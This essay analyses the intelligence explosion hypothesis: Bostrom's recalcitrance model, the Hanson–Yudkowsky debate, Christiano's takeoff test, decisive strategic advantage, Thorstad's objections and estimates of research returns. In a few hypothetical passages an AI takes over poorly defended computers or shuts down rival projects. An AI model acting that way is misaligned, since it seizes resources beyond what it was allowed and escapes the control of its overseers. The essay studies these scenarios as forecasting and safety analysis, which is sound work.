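The first two limits are real, but they matter only if systems are close to them. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 suggests that early language models were far from these limits. Bostrom also did not confine the process to a system's own code, since hardware and content are two of his three routes to improvement. The argument about data is stronger. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), systems that train on their own output without an outside signal get worse. The survey adds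 that this result sets no limit on what AI systems can achieve with some human direction. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can supply an outside signal without new observations of the world.

Benthall writes in the abstract that the paper "considers and rejects" the danger, but concedes twice in the text that the argument is not decisive. The argument shows that an explosion needs more than clever reprogramming, but not how fast the cost of data and hardware would rise.

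Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, later one of Chan's co-authors, on another possible reason for rising recalcitrance. Bengio suggested that AI might hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Human intelligence may face the same wall, which might explain why elephants and whales, with brains larger than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio called this a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

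### Whether intelligence is a number

Writing dI/dt requires treating intelligence as a single quantity. Davis argued that there is much less reason to expect a quick takeoff without this assumption. Speed and memory are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. He also objected that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if its users are willing to wait. And a large gain in intelligence, he argued, might bring little extra power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

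Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that the equations are a toy model and that the argument doesn't need them. He finds Chalmers's version, which uses programming ability and whatever other abilities go with it, more plausible than Bostrom's. On speed, he answered that saving time is exactly what matters. A scientist running a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. He acknowledged in a note that speed would help less if a discovery first required someone to build a particle accelerator.

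The reply about speed is convincing for work that consists mainly of thinking. The reply about measurement only partly succeeds. An explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but estimating how long it would take requires a quantity with a growth rate. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do all the mental tasks people can do when he claims that a superhuman AI would be better at designing AI, but that his equation needs a single number that feeds back into itself. A commenter replied that several abilities could improve at once, each helping the others. That is possible, but it replaces one equation with several, and the links between the abilities would have to be strong enough to produce an explosion.

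### Research effort and diminishing returns

Chalmers's proportionality thesis combined two claims that Bostrom's equation separates. One is that a more intelligent system does more or better design work, which belongs in the numerator. The other is that improvements don't become too hard to find, which belongs in the denominator, so someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. The crossover also differs from Chalmers's AI+ as a milestone, because it depends on who does the work and isn't tied to a fixed level of intelligence. Bostrom kept the idea of a defeater, and wrote in a note that if no takeoff ever happened, a defeater such as a catastrophe would probably be the reason.

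He was sceptical about turning all this into a forecast. Another note says that growth theory was too poorly developed to give authoritative predictions about an explosion, and that it was better used as a source of concepts. Later authors have used it for both. Many of them start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find. The term δL^λ corresponds to optimization power and A^(β−1) to recalcitrance. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A, the rate of progress is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β.

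Bostrom's cases fit this formula with λ equal to 1. Constant recalcitrance means β is 1, which gives exponential growth. Benthall's rising recalcitrance means β is 2, which gives linear growth. In the case that reaches infinity after 18 months, β is 0, so ideas don't become harder to find. This assumption is optimistic, since Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Bostrom knew that the inputs to chip-making had risen, but suggested in a note that hardware and software together might still have doubled every 18 months for a constant effort.

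An explosion doesn't require such favourable conditions, because growth in this formula still reaches infinity as long as β is smaller than λ. Testing whether it is smaller requires measuring the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback in AI development is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

The Jones model and Bostrom's equation both leave out delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses terms that closely resemble Bostrom's, calling the boost that better AI gives to research "recursive gain" and the growing difficulty of further progress "frontier hardness". It also includes the time an improvement takes to increase research productivity. In Bostrom's equation that delay is zero, and the system goes from 500 to 1,000 times its capacity at the crossover in about 19 hours. This would be impossible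 if each improved system took weeks to train.

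## Sudden and local, or gradual and widespread

Bostrom's equation describes one system inside one project. This makes it easy to confuse how abrupt the change will be with whether it will happen in one place or across the whole economy. Either an abrupt or a gradual change could be local or widespread.

| | Local | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | One AI improves itself over a weekend and overtakes the rest of the world | Cheap artificial workers spread everywhere, and the world economy starts to double every few months |
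| **Gradual** | Early humans pull ahead of chimpanzees over millions of years | Industrial technology spreads from country to country over two centuries |

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that chimpanzees never caught up with humans because useful new genes in early humans could not cross into the chimpanzee population. But knowledge does cross national borders. When he wrote the paper, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, partly because China could cheaply import what richer countries had already worked out.

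The two questions are still connected, because a fast process turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two projects follow the same path a week apart. The leader is about 3 per cent ahead if capability doubles every six months, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every day. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, a seven-day lead is enough for one AI to shut down or restrict all its competitors.

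### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

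The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

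Engelbart's team is a weak test of what AI could do, because people still did all the thinking and each improvement added little to the next. Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on this difference. He used "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and thought it helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. AI could also change where small insights come from. A company running millions of AI researchers would have a large community of builders in-house, though it would still lack what outside users learn by using tools for many different purposes.

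Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy each other, use the same technical standards or supply each other with parts. Most of these conditions have little to do with how fast the technology improves.

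Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, gave several reasons why one system might get far ahead of the others. One is that it could suddenly get more resources. He imagined an AI that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements, until it rents a great deal of computing power or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware. Another reason is that a few final changes to a design might have an enormous effect, as may have happened between chimpanzees and people, although he considered that evidence slight. He expected the real explosion when an AI came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do.

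He also argued that once improvements feed back into the ability to find more improvements, the process should either fade quickly or explode, and that steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This is too strong, because many different laws would produce steady progress for a long time. In Moravec's equations, for example, growth would look exponential for decades if the power p were 1.01, and if p were 0.5, it would slow in percentage terms but never stop.

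Hanson also argues from history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three occasions in the last few million years when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect, so he thinks one new factor, an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, is unlikely to have it. The gains were also shared more equally with each transition, and he attributes the transitions mainly to better ways of sharing innovations.

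Hanson himself calls the evidence from three cases weak. Yudkowsky objected that everyone picks a different comparison. Kurzweil compares AI with the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson compares it with farming and industry, and neither can persuade the other. This is a good objection to precise forecasts, such as Hanson's that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. It is weaker against his point about sharing, because anyone can check directly whether ideas spread between AI developers.

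### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to replace these comparisons with a quantity, the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

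In Chicago, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because k would have been below 1 without the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round returns.

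Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", returns are too low to sustain self-improvement. In "combustion", which he attributes to Hanson, returns are slightly above the break-even point and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an explosion, returns are far above that point and an AI can reinvest them quickly, for example by rewriting its software, without waiting for new chip factories. He expects an explosion, partly because of what he infers from evolution, chess and science.

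Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years. Yudkowsky sees no sign that progress slowed down, as it should have if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to modern humans. Brains became about four times as large, so greater intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. As brains became more efficient, they grew rather than shrinking to save energy, which suggests that extra brain tissue had become more valuable. If a blind process could keep improving brains under steady pressure, he argues, then researchers who can make themselves more intelligent should progress faster and faster.

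The fossil record shows which animals left descendants, so it is an indirect guide to how hard it is to design better minds. Selection for intelligence probably became more intense over time, so later steps may have taken more selection than the dates suggest. A small advantage in intelligence may also have brought a disproportionate reward in the competition for mates. Yudkowsky discusses both problems and replies that selection can't do much with tiny advantages, since even a mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population. This sets a minimum for how much each step helped the animal reproduce, but not for how much it added to general intelligence.

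Some of the gap between people and chimpanzees also comes from language and writing, which allow knowledge to build up over generations. A species that already has them can't gain as much by acquiring them again. Yudkowsky thinks machines that copy whole skills from one to another might take the same advantage much further, but the fossil record can't show whether they would.

Yudkowsky uses chess as evidence of how far software could surpass humans. Deep Rybka 3, a chess program that ran on 2.8 billion operations per second, was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov, whose brain had millions of times more processing power by a rough estimate. Yudkowsky infers that brains use their power inefficiently, in science as well as in chess, and that better software could go well beyond them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how hard such software is to find. Chess has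 fixed rules and a clear result, and people wrote the programs. The history of chess programs is also evidence against a local explosion, because progress sped up when programmers shared their code. Yudkowsky accepts this, and it helped convince him that the widespread scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

Yudkowsky thinks that adding people to a scientific field brings very little extra progress, and he attributes this mostly to people and their institutions. Scientists spend years learning what others already know and, as Solomonoff had also noted, can share ideas only through speech and writing. A start-up with ten employees often seems about as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand. Multiplying the world's population by a rough estimate of each brain's computing power gives about 10²⁶ operations per second, but Yudkowsky suspects that humanity effectively applies so little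 of this to a problem like improving AI that a well-funded project could buy the equivalent.

The same record could mean that AI will face similar difficulties. Research may consist of steps that have to happen in order, or the remaining problems may be harder. In the Jones model, machines that communicate better than people could raise λ, because they would get in each other's way less, but they would not change β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Yudkowsky says that the sociology of science is not his field, and he prefers the explanation that favours AI largely because he finds it more plausible.

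### Christiano's test

Hanson had expected brain emulation to come before other kinds of advanced AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, this made his position less relevant once machine learning advanced rapidly, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual change. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano observed that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will make it first. So before any AI can make the world economy grow by 100 per cent a year, another should make it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. Christiano expected a gap of years between the two.

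He also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts, a research group, has compared this test with economic history. At its usual growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double. To double in four years it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than world growth in modern times.

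A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how small the difference can be. Suppose AI can do anything people do, so its output adds to human output. In the table, human output grows by 3 per cent a year and AI output grows by a constant factor.

| AI output each year | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, compared with human output | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Result |
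|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| × 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| × 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| × 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

In the threefold case, AI goes from little more than 1 per cent of human output to near equality in four years, and total output doubles again in the next year. Few people would call that slow. Another post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, argues that "slow" makes people expect a long wait, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. If the date of superintelligence is fixed, a smoother path means that AI changes the world earlier. Yudkowsky has objected that the date isn't fixed, since a world with smooth progress might also reach superintelligence later.

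AI that falls just short of the threshold affects what happens when a later system crosses it. If such AI already does much of the research, developers will have found many of the easy improvements, and the next system will add less to a rate of progress that is already high. Rival companies will have systems nearly as good, and governments will have had some warning.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that something almost finished may be almost useless. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not just slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful. This is convincing for products that companies sell, but less so for a system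 whose main use is building its successor, because a company could improve that system for years with little effect on the wider economy.

The test also measures economic output rather than what AI can do. If AI improves smoothly but regulators, hospitals and factories adopt it slowly, superintelligence could arrive before world output has ever doubled in four years. The takeoff would then count as fast even though the technology made no sudden jump. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

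### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom was mainly interested in what a leading project could do with its lead. In *Superintelligence* he defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. A project that used it to suppress its rivals could create a *singleton*, a world order in which a single agency makes the most important decisions. Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual lead in major technologies, from a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, it would probably be over before the next project's began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. For lengths in between, either outcome would be possible.

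Such an advantage is harder to get in Christiano's picture, because the leader's rivals would also have powerful AI. If capability doubles in a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 41 per cent more capable than its rivals' AI. That is unlikely to be enough for world domination, unless the lead keeps growing or a small edge in something like cyberattack is decisive. Even a large lead may not be decisive, or its owner may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world.

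An intelligence explosion with no single winner could still leave most people behind, unless some of the AI systems had the goal of helping them or people owned enough of what the systems produced. Yudkowsky points out that AI systems could trade improved algorithms among themselves, but that nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

### The record up to late 2026

By late 2026, events had counted against one version of the sudden and local picture. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky claimed that a cheap and unnoticed "small project machine in a basement" could take over the world in about a weekend. The leading systems have instead come from large companies that spend billions on computing. Several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have systems of similar ability and release new ones every few months, and no company has kept a large public lead for long.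 AI also began to do a substantial part of AI research while it was still worse than human researchers at much of the work. These developments are evidence against the idea that AI would contribute little until one crucial insight set off the explosion.

The record also supports Hanson's claim that ideas would spread. The leading companies now use broadly similar neural networks, and methods that work for one soon appear at others. In 2013 Yudkowsky had given some weight to the possibility that AI designs would vary, making it hard for one project to use another's improvements.

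Other parts of the record look more like Yudkowsky's local scenario. He listed a small number of leading projects and secrecy about research as conditions that favour it, and both now hold at the frontier. Companies generally do not trade their best models and methods, although Hanson's picture would suggest that they do. They catch up with each other by hiring staff, reading what others publish and rediscovering the rest.

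Christiano's prediction that AI would be widely useful well before it was superintelligent has come true. His economic test has not been settled, because world output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year. If superintelligence arrives within the next few years, the takeoff will probably count as fast by that test, even though AI was useful for years beforehand.

We can't tell from any of this what will happen when AI can do research without people. Yudkowsky predicted in 2013 that a mind improving itself without outside help would either get stuck or break through into rapid growth. Today's systems improve with the help of thousands of researchers, so they haven't tested this prediction. Companies that stay a few months apart while people set the pace of research could quickly develop a much larger gap in capability if that pace rose, as the example of the seven-day lead shows.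 Public releases are also an incomplete guide to who is ahead, because a company can use a better system for its own research long before selling it.

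## Diminishing returns and the threshold for acceleration

Whether AI progress would speed up once machines did the research depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chalmers doubted that rising difficulty would stop the process, and Bostrom, in the better-known of his two cases, assumed that improvements would get steadily easier. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither justified assuming the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. This is the strongest philosophical objection to the hypothesis because Thorstad accepts almost everything else in the argument.

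### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough. In the 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he takes the hypothesis to mean accelerating growth that lasts until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth may be too slow for that: at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. He gives five reasons to expect less:

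1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. One bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it becomes at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints, such as shortages of energy and capital, or the size of atoms.
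5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it, so exponential improvement in hardware may bring only modest gains.

Thorstad then looks for arguments strong enough to overcome these doubts. According to him, Chalmers offers only a comparison between Turing and an average person. He sorts Bostrom's supporting arguments into three groups. The first describes plausible improvements, such as more hardware or more reading, without showing that they would lead to superintelligence. The second, which includes the idea that one last insight might be enough, only restates the hope that an explosion will happen, and the third relies on a misreading of history.

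Thorstad remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress to read, and that this knowledge has helped us only to a limited extent. The comparison isn't quite fair, since no one has read it all, but wide reading alone did not make language models superintelligent either.

Thorstad's historical objection is more damaging. Bostrom's scenario, in which capability reaches infinity in 18 months, assumes that computing capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since doubling the capacity of computer chips took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as it had in 1971. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, while Bostrom's argument requires it to fall. Better software might have made up the difference, as Bostrom suggests, but that claim would need its own evidence.

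### How fast ideas get harder to find

The figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They find that research productivity, the rate of progress that a given amount of research effort produces, has been falling.

Thorstad adds examples from other fields. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so the same spending bought about half as much yield growth.

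He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the remaining ones are warier and live deeper. Research productivity declines partly because each newcomer has to master a growing stock of knowledge, and AI researchers might cope with this better than people. But the main cause is that the remaining discoveries are harder to make, so replacing people with machines would not remove it. He argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

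This argument leaves out how much progress the extra effort produced. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of capacity. Ideas got harder to find, but slowly compared with the growth in capacity. If each doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, their number would have grown about five times as fast as needed to sustain that pace.

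Chips do not do research by themselves, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that critics have challenged the choice of measure for research effort, especially for chips. The example still shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. The outcome depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast the research workforce grows.

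### Exponential effort and linear progress

For his fifth reason, Thorstad cites work by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and two colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

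The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument about science in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Science already improves itself, because discoveries provide better tools for making discoveries. Yet its progress, as Chollet sees it, has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that most human ability comes from a civilisation built over generations rather than from individual brains.

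Chess ratings show that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, by converting gains in its Elo rating into gains in software efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing power needed to play at a given level. In their conversion, a gain of about 99 Elo points corresponds to a doubling of efficiency, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in efficiency. Economists' standard model of research predicts that exponential growth in effort will produce linear gains in rating whether the returns are high or low, so this pattern alone can't show that an explosion is impossible. It does support the narrower worry that huge gains in efficiency may bring much smaller gains in whatever people care about.

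Chollet's comparison with science also leaves out that if AI systems do the research, better software can let the same chips run more of them. A scientific discovery doesn't automatically produce more scientists, whose numbers depend on population, education and budgets.

### From proportionality to a measurable threshold

Economists build this difference into the Jones model, and the result is a modern replacement for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The model is

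dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A now stands for algorithmic efficiency and the other symbols keep their meaning. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(1/A) dA/dt = δL^λ A^(−β)

If λ, the exponent for crowding among researchers, is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 per cent. If β, the exponent for ideas becoming harder to find, is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by about 24 per cent.

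When people do the research, keeping efficiency growing at a constant rate means hiring more of them. The larger workforce has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio

r = λ/β

is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and his co-authors call it the *returns to research effort*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5.

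Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord writes their labour as L = CA, where C is the compute that runs them. If C is fixed, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

(1/A) dA/dt = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, only the last term changes. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce doubles, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.5 doublings of effort for the next round.

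Unlike the proportionality thesis, this condition does not involve intelligence, and it allows returns to diminish, provided they do so more slowly than the workforce adds to progress. But in this model, AI researchers become more numerous, not more intelligent. Chan and colleagues explain that L = CA holds exactly only if A measures how efficiently a system of a given ability runs. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a system, efficiency gains lead to better researchers rather than more of them, and anyone using the model has to assume how many ordinary researchers a better one equals.

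### Two cases on either side of the threshold

A small difference between λ and β is enough to determine whether growth accelerates or slows. The table compares λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6. One unit of time is how long efficiency would take to double at its starting growth rate. "Pace" is the growth rate relative to its starting value.

| Time | Pace (r = 1.5) | Efficiency (r = 1.5) | Pace (r = 0.67) | Efficiency (r = 0.67) |
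|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 57 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 7,400 | 0.55 | 21 |
| 6.5 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.53 | 25 |
| 7.2 | no finite value | no finite value | 0.50 | 32 |

In the accelerating case, the pace is 1/(1 − t/7.2), which reaches ten after about 6.5 units and infinity after about 7.2. In the slowing case, it is 1/(1 + t/7.2), which falls to half after about 7.2 units. If efficiency starts by doubling every nine months, as it did on average for models matching GPT-2, the tenfold pace arrives after nearly five years, so being above the threshold does not guarantee a quick explosion.

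Most of the acceleration also comes late. With these exponents, efficiency has to improve 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, before the pace is ten times higher. If algorithms could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a limit, the pace would peak at about four times its starting value. Anyone who forecasts a tenfold acceleration must therefore also expect that algorithms can improve at least 100,000-fold.

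A burst of fast progress is possible even below the threshold. The equations describe how the pace changes after full automation, but automation could also raise the pace at the outset by adding a vast number of researchers. With λ at 0.4, making progress eight times faster takes about 180 times as much research labour, which is less than the jump from thousands of people to millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues consider possible. If efficiency had been doubling every nine months and r were 0.67, this initial speedup would mean that the next five doublings took about eight months instead of nearly four years. After those doublings, progress would still be four times as fast as before automation.

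This would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, since it compresses years of progress into months. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, therefore warn that r mainly determines what happens in the long run. If r is below 1, the feedback loop eventually dies out, but a great deal of progress may happen first.

The value of r also does not determine how fast an explosion runs, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, r is 1.5, as in the accelerating case above, but the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 2.6 units instead of 6.5. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which does reflect the speed. Ord's r is 1.2 in the accelerating case above and 0.8 in the slowing one, while λ/β is 1.5 and 0.67. Both quantities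 have their threshold at 1, but their values are not interchangeable. Here r always means λ/β.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of an output by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors used a related method and got about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues added random variation to the Jones model, fitted it to the same data and got about 0.25. If technology in general behaved like this, automating research would not lead to sustained acceleration without growth in other inputs.

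Software may have higher returns than the economy as a whole. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates to argue that a software intelligence explosion was a real possibility. Software still has diminishing returns, so β in the Jones model is above zero for software too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, along with Erdil and colleagues, for the finding that software progress would not accelerate without AI's contribution to the research.

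Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They measured research output as the average yearly reduction in the computing resources needed to reach a given performance, and research effort as the number of papers published in each area. They started with wide ranges for the unknown quantities and used the data to narrow them. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models ran from about 1.1 to 3.2, which is entirely above the threshold for acceleration. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included the threshold.

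Ho and Whitfill then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. They weighted compute at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, which gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1.

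| Source | What improved | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors | US productivity | Research spending adjusted for wages | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues | US productivity | The same | 0.25 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three areas of AI | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | AI companies' staff and compute | 1 |

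The last two figures count compute as part of research effort, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill allow for this by multiplying r by labour's share of research effort, which is about a third. All their central estimates then fall below 1, including those based on papers. Whether this correction is right depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested this by fitting two models to company data, with opposite results.

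Chan and colleagues omit the correction and use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times its present speed, and AI would advance as far in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

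The 17-month estimate is less certain than the value of r used to calculate it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is about right even if each exponent is wrong, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r and a more typical λ of 0.6, Chan and colleagues' method gives about three years for the tenfold acceleration instead of a year and a half.

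### Why historical estimates are fragile

Even a long data series can reveal little about λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues had US productivity figures for every year from 1948 to 2014, but productivity and research effort both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. The ratio of λ to β is fairly clear from such data, but nobody can tell how much of the change in growth comes from a larger workforce and how much from ideas getting harder to find. For separating λ from β, the 67 observations were worth only about three.

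When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to a hundred resampled versions of the data, they found a more basic problem. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. They concluded that the data give only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, affected productivity at all. Most people would believe on other grounds that research raises productivity, but the estimate of r then depends partly on that belief.

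There is even less evidence on AI. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate of efficiency for each area, not a yearly series, so they had to assume steady progress. Estimates of that average also differ. If research effort triples every year, the lowest rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, 1.5-fold a year, gives an r of about 0.37, while the highest, tenfold, gives about 2.1. Whether r is above or below the threshold can therefore depend solely on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

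Counting research effort is at least as difficult. Counting only papers on language processing leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, modern language models use "residual connections", which let signals skip layers of a network and came largely from work on computer vision. Counting all papers on computer vision, however, would include much irrelevant research. Counting only AI companies leaves out universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. A narrow count often exaggerates growth in a new field because it starts from a very small number.

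Labour and compute also grew together throughout the period, and some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, brings much larger savings when developers have a great deal of training compute. Some of the gains credited to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates of r too high for a world in which compute is fixed. They also say r might be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and because a more intelligent AI researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

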